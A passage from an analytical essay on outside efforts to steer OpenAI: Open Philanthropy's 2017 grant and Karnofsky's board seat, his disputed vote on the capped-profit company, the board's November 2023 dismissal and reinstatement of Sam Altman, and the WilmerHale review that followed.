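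Open Philanthropy also admitted that it found it very hard to predict or plan ten or more years ahead. It thought working closely with OpenAI would leave it better placed to respond to whatever happened, and it valued this above any particular line of research. This matches the asset model that Dafoe published three years later, with the board seat as the asset. Open Philanthropy thought the seat would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, since OpenAI would then probably be an extraordinarily important organisation. It was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

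The reasoning explains why someone would want to be close to OpenAI much better than it explains how closeness would change what OpenAI did. The published terms list things Karnofsky would argue for, but don't require OpenAI to act on even his good arguments. They include no minimum safety budget and no right to delay a release.

Open Philanthropy probably saw little need for such terms, because it regarded OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself. The two organisations had disagreed when OpenAI launched, because OpenAI stressed distributing AI broadly while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected that some might appear later.

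### Housemates and a fiancée

Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the page announcing the grant, and also disclosed that OpenAI staff had reviewed the page before publication.

These ties were useful for oversight because Karnofsky could learn from friends what was worrying the researchers and didn't have to rely on what the chief executive chose to tell the board. Open Philanthropy listed existing informal relationships among its reasons to expect good communication.

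They also made it harder to know whether the judgement behind the grant was independent. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. Later events suggest the advisers were right, but a funder that relies on a grantee's employees to assess the grantee's importance should want a second opinion from people with nothing at stake. Open Philanthropy did consult other AI labs and safety organisations, but it did not publish what they said.

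Daniela Amodei also later worked on safety and policy at OpenAI. A director whose close family work for an organisation has reason to care how it treats them, and his colleagues have reason to wonder about his loyalties when he objects to something, as Karnofsky was doing over an important matter by 2019.

### The vote on the capped-profit company

When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit was to receive whatever the company earned above the limits on investors' returns. A charity that puts its staff, research and name into a business is owed a fair share of it in return. If its contribution is undervalued, investors get part of what should have gone to the charitable purpose.

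Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the board's decision in a 2026 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The blogger thezvi reproduced the passage in *OpenAI #16*. By their account, Karnofsky argued that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit and said, "I can't do that in good faith." According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent, which the reporters call a potential falsification of business records.

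OpenAI disputes the account. It told the magazine that several employees recall Karnofsky abstaining, and it produced the minutes.

The minutes can't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about their accuracy. The employees' memories are separate evidence, though they concern a meeting seven years earlier and were relayed by the company. The notes date from the time, but it matters who wrote them. Elsewhere in the profile, Farrow and Marantz draw on notes by Dario Amodei, who became Karnofsky's brother-in-law and now runs a rival company. Karnofsky's quoted remark doesn't help much, since a director who can't support something in good faith might vote no or abstain. thezvi calls the episode securities fraud in a heading, a much stronger claim than the reporters made.

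Both sides agree that Karnofsky didn't vote for the structure, and that it went ahead.

### What a single director can do

A director who opposes something alone loses the vote. His vote decides the outcome only when the other directors split evenly, which is rare on a board that mostly agrees with its chief executive. On a hypothetical board of nine, the other eight directors would split four to four about 27% of the time if each voted by coin toss, but less than 0.5% of the time if each independently had a 90% chance of backing the chief executive.

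Karnofsky's colleagues could have disagreed with him after careful thought. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. She said in a deposition that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she arrived, according to Piedmont Exedra's report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Many people then saw the profit cap as an honest attempt to raise money without giving up the mission.

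A lone dissenter can make a decision harder by demanding documents, forcing the others to give reasons, or resigning and explaining why. He can also have his objection written down, which might matter because, as the lawyer reportedly warned, the officials who supervise charities could later find a recorded "no" and start asking questions. If The New Yorker's account is right, the change in the minutes took away most of the practical value of Karnofsky's vote. He could have insisted on a correction or gone public, but there is no public sign that he did either, and he stayed on the board for about two more years.

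Staying was a reasonable choice for someone whose plan depended on being trusted. Resigning over the valuation would have been a loud protest, but he would have lost his say in every later decision about safety. But the same reasoning applies to the next disagreement, and a director who keeps waiting for a more serious one may never resign.

He also had less bargaining power than in 2017. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, more than 400 times the $30 million grant, so by then Open Philanthropy could not have put much pressure on OpenAI by declining to renew it.

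Directors also need to know what is going on. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman made a private pact with two fellow founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, under which he would become chief executive and would resign if both of them thought it necessary. All three confirm the pact existed. Brockman says it was informal and that Altman offered it unprompted, and Altman disputes the suggestion that it was a deal for the title. Karnofsky had joined the board specifically to help oversee governance, and choosing and removing the chief executive is a board's most important job, but the rest of the board found out about the pact only later.

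### The questions Open Philanthropy set for itself

Open Philanthropy listed three questions for following up the grant:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How well did Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders on the main issues about risk?

If Open Philanthropy's aim was to be close to an organisation that would matter, it backed the right one. OpenAI became more important than almost anyone outside it expected in 2017, and its release of ChatGPT frightened Google into reorganising its AI research.

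The record on agreement with the leaders is worse. Within two years of joining the board, Karnofsky refused to support the most important change to OpenAI's structure since its founding. In 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, after long conflict with Altman. The relationship did not collapse, because Open Philanthropy had said it wouldn't be surprised by disagreements and Karnofsky still thought fairly well of OpenAI. But the shared values that had made the partnership attractive were a poor guide to what OpenAI's leaders would do once they needed billions of dollars.

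The most important question is what the board seat changed, and there is little public evidence on it. A defender of the grant on the funder's side, who had discussed it with Karnofsky, later described Karnofsky's role as making room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. That is a believable account of a useful director, but the defender named no decision that Karnofsky changed. Other supporters credit the grant with OpenAI's growing interest in alignment, but OpenAI already employed Amodei and Christiano, who both cared about alignment before Karnofsky arrived. One supporter thought the grant was justified when OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment in July 2023, about two years after Karnofsky had left.

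Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three-year term, when it would assess whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risks and whether the partnership was helping it become one. In November 2025, more than five years after the term ended, the grant page still listed the thorough review as planned and gave no findings. Open Philanthropy may have completed the review privately or published it elsewhere.

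### Why outsiders can't check the benefits

People close to the grant say they are not free to describe what it achieved. The defender who had talked to Karnofsky wasn't sure what he could legally share. Another person recalled hearing an Open Philanthropy researcher say that the seat had led to positive changes, but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from explaining them.

Directors have good reasons to keep secrets. A board can't discuss an unreleased system or a manager's failings frankly if any member might describe the meeting in public, and a director known to talk would soon be told less. But outsiders can't judge the strategy if its results are secret. To credit Karnofsky with a change, they would need to know what OpenAI had planned, what he said and what happened next. They would also need to know about the times he failed. Without that information, he can neither claim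 credit for preventing something reckless nor be blamed for achieving very little.

This was a particular problem for a grant that Open Philanthropy justified by its partnership with OpenAI. If the grant had paid for research, anyone could have read the papers. Karnofsky's best-documented act as a director became public seven years later, through two reporters, and people still disagree about how he voted.

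Christiano now seems to favour a stricter standard, which the benefits of the 2017 partnership don't meet. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, announced that he was joining its board and safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

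### Whether the money made OpenAI faster

Critics of the grant think it brought dangerous systems closer by helping OpenAI grow. The blogger Ben Hoffman (not the OpenAI backer Reid Hoffman) made an early version of the argument in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people had called the seat cheap, since $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's founders had announced. Hoffman replied that if the money hardly mattered, OpenAI must have wanted something else in return, which he took to be Open Philanthropy's public support. Commenters pointed out that pledges are not cash and that the $30 million might matter a good deal. He answered that this was no better, because the grant would then be expanding an organisation he believed was increasing the danger.

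The dilemma is a good one, but it leaves out the possible benefits. If Karnofsky improved OpenAI's decisions enough, the grant could have been worthwhile even though it helped OpenAI grow.

How much the $30 million grant could have sped up OpenAI depends on what other funding OpenAI could get. One critic compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. The numbers are invented, but they can be used to calculate what 30 extra draws would add.

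| Other money available | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | Chance with the grant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% | about 10 points |
| $300 million | 95% | 96% | about 1 point |
| $1 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | close to zero |

The grant made almost no difference to OpenAI's speed if the lab could really have drawn on the full $1 billion, but it mattered quite a lot if the lab had only $100 million or so.

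The defender on the funder's side rejected the comparison. As a board member of Vicarious, another pure research laboratory, he had watched it raise several rounds of money from investors who needed only an exciting story and some modest milestones. He thought OpenAI would almost certainly have got started without Open Philanthropy. Most likely, he thought, it would have run short of money sooner, and would have held its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Or the first donors might have given more. He hoped Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down.

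Another critic asked why OpenAI would have given up a board seat if it had equally good offers elsewhere. The defender answered that young organisations routinely give seats to major backers, and that Altman had seen the seat more as a friendly invitation than a sale. This is plausible, and OpenAI may have valued Karnofsky's advice apart from the money.

The defender is probably right that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, but the grant may still have affected its speed. Musk gave $38 million, far less than the announced billion might have led people to expect, and a donor who could cover a fifth of a year's costs was not easy to replace quickly. Even in the defender's scenario, the grant changed when OpenAI needed investors. It is hard to say whether that sped things up or slowed them down. A nonprofit with three more years of donations could do more research before it had anything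 to sell. If OpenAI had turned to investors in 2018, it might have had more money, more pressure to release products, and no Karnofsky on the board to object to the terms.

The grant may also have sped up AI development by encouraging people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI. One supporter of the grant guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. He thought this mattered far more than the money, but he didn't think the grant was responsible for most of them being there. If the grant accounted for 1% of the effect, it brought advanced AI forward by about two to eleven days. Nobody has good evidence for the size of the total effect or the grant's share of it.

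These estimates must be weighed against benefits that are confidential. One participant in an online debate about the grant said that making the race 0.001% faster would be an excellent trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Another replied that the true speed-up was much higher. Neither could measure the 5%. Microsoft's billions surely did more than the grant to speed OpenAI up after 2019, which limits the possible harm from the grant but doesn't show that Karnofsky achieved enough to outweigh it.

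Karnofsky has defended the grant moderately. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is, other things being equal, bad. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI was a negative force. He also wanted to keep that debate separate from the grant. Much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he said this had brought benefits. His overall verdict is unclear. In the transcript, he declines to call the grant one of Open Philanthropy's better ones and also denies that it was one of the worse ones. This may be a lukewarm judgement or a favourable one that was transcribed wrongly.

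### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, more than a year after the grant's three-year term had ended. He cited a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, where he later took a job. It would have been hard for him to stay, because directors see an organisation's plans and his wife was now helping to run a competitor. The potential conflict arose from the same relationships that had made him unusually well informed about OpenAI in 2017.

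Some people concerned about AI risk later argued that losing the seat had destroyed the value of the grant, and wondered why nobody had fought harder to keep it. The published terms gave Open Philanthropy little leverage, because they provided for Karnofsky to join the board but included no right to name his successor. He could only recommend someone, and he endorsed Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

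OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". She brought no grant and didn't represent Open Philanthropy, but she had the same vote that Karnofsky had held. In November 2023 she and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman.

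## The attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday he had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. People concerned about AI risk had hoped that sympathetic directors would make OpenAI safer mainly by persuading its leaders. The four directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, so they used their strongest formal power instead.

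### Who sat on the board

The directors ran OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the capped-profit company that built and sold the models. They could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they chose new directors themselves. Microsoft had no seat on the board, despite having invested billions.

| Director | Position | Voted to dismiss Altman | On the board after his return |
|---|---|---|---|
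| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | No | No, until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and the board's chairman | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown research centre | Yes | No |

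Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and worked there full time. The other three were independent directors and held no shares. Toner had joined the board after Karnofsky left it, with his endorsement. McCauley was also on the board of Effective Ventures, a central organisation in effective altruism. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company.

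Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described all three as having deep ties to effective altruism. In September 2023, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors was an effective altruist. D'Angelo's ties were mostly to a business colleague, so it is misleading to treat the three as a bloc that the movement had placed on the board.

The board's formal power to dismiss Altman depended on how its members felt about him. The independent directors had only three of the six votes, so they needed one of the founders. Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but hadn't thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in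 quick succession.

The directors were entitled to dismiss Altman. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that it is appropriate for a nonprofit's board to dismiss a chief executive if it decides he isn't advancing the mission. OpenAI's own review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion.

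### What the directors said Altman had done

The main written evidence was a set of memos that Sutskever prepared in the autumn of 2023. In the New Yorker profile that thezvi discusses, Farrow and Marantz described about seventy pages of internal messages and other documents. Sutskever testified that his memo on Altman was 52 pages long and that he wrote a similar one about Brockman, which may explain the higher page count in the profile. On the first page of the Altman memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other.

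Sutskever said the independent directors had asked for the memo, and that D'Angelo was probably the one who asked whether he had screenshots. Most or all of these came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing message because he worried about leaks. He withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

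One of the more specific charges concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023. According to the memo, Altman told Murati that the model didn't need approval from the company's internal safety board, and cited the general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative has since called the matter "not a big deal".

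Kwon's message is useful evidence because he wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to harm Altman. But Sutskever never spoke to Kwon and admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had eventually gone through the safety review. His memo named several people the directors might want to interview, but he hadn't interviewed them himself and recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had learned no facts that changed his view.

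Murati later supported the general charge under oath. In testimony that the jury heard in May 2026, she said she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever confirmed at the trial that Altman's conduct had included "undermining and pitting executives against one another", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When he gave his deposition, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His evidence is more credible because he had little to gain by criticising Altman.

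### What the board did not know

Toner gave her own examples in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman had made oversight difficult for years by withholding information and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about on Twitter.

Altman answered that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release. The model behind it had been available for about eight months, and he had talked to the board about the company's wider release plans. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one by one, accepts that the board wasn't told but doubts that this was misconduct, since nobody has shown that the directors had set a rule about which releases Altman had to report. That seems fair, because hardly anyone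 expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and it is easy to judge the decision by how important ChatGPT later became.

Toner also said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had put the fund in his name temporarily, because that was the quickest way to start, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. Even if that is true, the directors needed to know about the arrangement, because they couldn't judge his independence without knowing what he owned.

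The examples about safety are more serious. At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one for adapting the model to particular tasks and the other for using it as a personal assistant.

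As McCauley was leaving the meeting, an employee asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early model there without completing a required safety review. Farrow and Marantz call it an early version of ChatGPT, while thezvi calls it an early GPT-4. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning the release.

Neither episode seems to have caused a disaster, but directors who are supposed to oversee safety have to know whether the company carries out its own reviews. In one case they found out because Toner asked for documents, and in the other because an employee happened to speak up. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, and that this made it basically impossible to tell how well those processes were working.

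### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner published an academic paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman told her that she had harmed the company. Sutskever testified that he found the paper a strange thing for a director to publish and "not far from obviously inappropriate". At one point he told Altman that he supported asking her to leave the board.

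Altman then approached other directors one by one. According to The New York Times, he told some of them that McCauley wanted Toner removed, but when they asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported only that he had left one director with a misleading impression of what another thought. Toner accused him of lying to push her out. Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

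The evidence on these calls was equivocal in 2024, according to the claim-by-claim check, because the newspapers' anonymous sources could have been Toner and McCauley themselves. The case against Altman's honesty has since become stronger. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Testimony about his general conduct can't establish what he said about Toner on the calls, and no recording or note of the calls is public.

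Toner said the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman when the quarrel began, so the paper was not the main cause, but it did give them a reason to hurry. If Altman had replaced Toner with someone friendlier to him, his opponents would have had only three of the six votes, too few to dismiss him.

### Friday: the dismissal

Altman was in Las Vegas for a motor race when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read out a short statement dismissing him. The directors appointed Murati as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his job and report to the new chief executive. The board used its formal power to do all this, and at first it worked. Microsoft heard about the dismissal only moments in advance.

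In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and that the directors had reached this conclusion through a "deliberative review process". It gave no examples. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

The first departures came that same day, when Brockman resigned and three more people left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). They had no vote on Altman's future, but the board could not make them stay. Brockman's loyalty to Altman also made the founders' old pact useless, since Sutskever could not invoke it alone.

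### The weekend: silence and phone calls

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The investor Ron Conway, Airbnb's co-founder Brian Chesky and the political consultant Chris Lehane joined by video and phone. Altman later said that, judging by his call records, he had spent over half of each day on the phone. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

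On legal advice, the directors had kept their public statement short, and they added very little to it. Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board but was an investor in the company and a director of Microsoft, called around to find out what Altman had done. He was looking for something like embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. Lehane insisted that rogue effective altruists had carried out a coup, and the directors, who had a different explanation, did not give it.

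In a tense private call, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this. He told Farrow and Marantz that he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force.

Sutskever testified that the directors also spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. He was very unhappy with the idea, but remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This is Sutskever's recollection alone. If it is right, the directors were considering putting OpenAI's staff under a rival run by people who had fallen out with Altman, which they could hardly have expected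 the staff to welcome.

When the board dismissed Altman, Thrive Capital, a venture firm run by Josh Kushner, was close to completing an investment that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Within hours, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. "We just immediately went to war," Kushner said later. Thrive had some formal power over the sale because it could still decline to buy, but it used that power on behalf of Altman, whom Kushner had known for years.

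### Sunday and Monday: the board runs out of people

The directors soon lost the support of their interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, trial documents show that she was discussing his possible return with him while privately supporting the board's original decision.

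On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board had the legal right to appoint whoever it liked, but neither of the two people it appointed within three days would defend its decision to dismiss Altman.

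Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. It was willing to hire any OpenAI employees who followed them, which made it much easier for the staff to threaten to resign.

According to *Mira Murati's deposition*, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Semafor reported that this was nearly all of the staff and that they wanted the directors to resign. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Colleagues called and messaged some employees who hesitated, imploring them to sign, so the number of signatures overstates how many people felt strongly. But the directors couldn't have known how many were bluffing. The employees' only formal right was to quit, and personal loyalty, pressure from colleagues and the pending share sale all encouraged them to threaten it together.

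Sutskever's change of mind left three directors defending a decision that had needed four votes. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). A more cynical explanation is that he was protecting his vested shares, which *Highlights musk v altman openai* valued at $4 billion. He said under oath that he wasn't worried about losing them, and he lost his board seat when Altman returned.

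### Tuesday: reinstatement

The directors could have refused to give in. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told them that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that its collapse would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

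Toner's point is defensible for a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity, which might do more good by closing than by building something dangerous. But it was much weaker once Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, most of its researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, outside the control of any nonprofit board.

On 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Only they could reappoint him and choose a new board, so they still had some bargaining power. They insisted on an independent investigation of the allegations against him. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board.

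Altman had a large say in who would replace the departing directors. He texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to suggest a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. Those three became the new board. Taylor had run technology at Facebook, and Summers had been president of Harvard. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted a description of Nadella as "instrumental" in both reinstating Altman and choosing the directors. McCauley testified that when Taylor was considered for the board earlier, his deference to Altman had concerned her.

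### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale, a large law firm, to review what had happened. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale concluded that:

- the directors had lost trust in Altman, and their public statement had accurately described their reasons;
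- the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances;
- the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company;
- the directors had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Good Morning America went further than the summary when it reported the last finding as meaning that the removal wasn't warranted. A board may have good reasons to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss. Taylor himself said that the former directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

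The finding on safety is harder to reconcile with what Toner and McCauley have said. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner testified that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News. Both accounts can be true. Even if the directors did not believe that any particular product was dangerous, they believed that Altman's reports were unreliable, and they would have to depend on those reports when a dangerous product came along.

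People close to the inquiry disagree about how thorough it was. Six of them told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. An employee who gave an interview said the investigators cared only about "the narrow range of what happened during the board drama", not Altman's longer record. Others held back because they doubted the investigators would protect their anonymity. Some of the lawyers replied that the review was independent and comprehensive, and Taylor called it thorough. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

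thezvi calls the investigation "mostly fake". That is too strong for an exercise on this scale, and some of its findings supported the old board. The better complaint concerns what the lawyers were looking for. If they searched mainly for crimes, as people involved have said, they could clear Altman without deciding whether his directors had been right to distrust him.

In March 2024 journalists wrote that OpenAI had not published WilmerHale's report. People involved later said that nobody had written one, and that the firm had briefed Summers and Taylor orally. Taylor said that after those briefings there was "no need for a formal written report". Companies often keep internal investigations private, but they sometimes release more after a public scandal. In 2017 Uber published thirteen pages from the inquiry into its culture, compared with about 800 words from OpenAI.

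Without a report, the new directors could have had at most an oral briefing on the findings, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their support for Altman. The claim-by-claim check of Toner's interview had counted that support in his favour, mistakenly saying that at least five directors had read the findings and still wanted him in charge. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, which a person with direct knowledge of the situation called "an absolute, outright lie".

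OpenAI's board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also set up a whistleblower hotline, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and added three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the jury in 2026 that the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. They probably had more knowledge of how to run a board, which Sutskever thought the old directors lacked.

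### Too few allies, too little explanation or too much money

The directors had few allies outside the board. Sutskever said that he didn't interact often with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal either way, which was a surprising misjudgement for a chief scientist who had worked there since the beginning. The independent directors knew the staff less well and were even less likely to predict the reaction.

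The directors who dismissed Altman could not easily have recruited allies in advance. If they had sounded out Microsoft or the senior staff, Altman would probably have heard about it, and he was already trying to remove Toner. They chose secrecy to protect their majority, so the people whose cooperation they needed learned of the decision at the same time as everyone else. They could still have done more within the small group that knew, such as talking to the possible witnesses named in Sutskever's memo. Those conversations might have produced stronger evidence or an early warning that the staff would revolt.

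The directors also explained themselves badly. Semafor cited an early report that they hadn't thought they needed lawyers or communications professionals. That seems wrong about lawyers, because they followed legal advice on the public statement. But they also needed advice on keeping hundreds of employees, which is different from advice on avoiding a lawsuit. A page of specific examples on the first evening, such as the missing GPT-4 approvals, might have persuaded Shear and given undecided staff a reason to wait.

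A better explanation from the directors probably wouldn't have been enough to make the dismissal last. Toner gave her examples in 2024 and much of the sworn evidence became public over the next two years, but Altman remained chief executive throughout. A full account in the first few hours might have had more effect, because people had not yet committed themselves to him. But many of the directors' examples are small when taken one at a time, and Toner said that Altman had an innocuous explanation for each. The directors' case depended on a pattern that would have been difficult to convey over a weekend.

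The board also faced financial pressure that perhaps no board could have overcome. Altman's dismissal threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Microsoft could afford to hire almost the whole company. The independent directors held no shares, so they could judge Altman without worrying about their own wealth, but nearly everyone they needed to persuade had money at stake.

I'd be wary of stating this as a general rule, because the same sort of money can also remove a chief executive.

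Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber, resigned as its chief executive in 2017 under pressure from investors. OpenAI's investors wanted Altman to stay, largely because they trusted him and didn't know what the company would be worth without him. The directors' position was very difficult because the people who controlled the money supported Altman. Of the directors' two avoidable mistakes, failing to win over even a few of those people was probably worse than explaining the dismissal poorly.

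Altman had far more influence through personal relationships than the people who were supposed to oversee him. He had spent years raising money from investors, recruiting staff and working with Nadella, and could call any of them when he needed help. The independent directors had other jobs and came in for meetings. A chief executive has more time and more to offer than an adviser, and can build trust with the people whose cooperation the adviser would need in a dispute.

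Before the week was over, Jaan Tallinn, the early DeepMind investor, told Semafor that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" (EA is effective altruism) and that the world shouldn't rely on them "working as intended". Tallinn had helped to fund this approach. He said he was still confused about what had happened, but noted that traders on a prediction market thought it was bad for AI risk.

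Altman has made a similar point about his own board. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, he said that the directors could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider. When his lawyer questioned him again, he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. All three decisions were legally the directors' own, but they made the last two because almost all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave.

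## What safety staff obtained from OpenAI's leaders, and why many left in 2024

In November 2023 more than 750 OpenAI employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Safety staff could make the same threat, but there were far fewer of them. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, had about 25 members left when OpenAI closed it ten months later.

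Safety staff had better access than any donor or outside director. They saw unreleased models, talked to managers every day and could object to a plan while it was still a draft. They also had some say in the plans because they designed the tests for new models and wrote up the results. If their managers ignored them, they could leave and perhaps explain why in public.

Leaving is an odd threat for safety staff to make, though. Losing its best engineers makes a company's products worse, but it may release them sooner without people asking for delays. The threat works only if leaders want the safety research for its own sake or worry about what departing staff will say.

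### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

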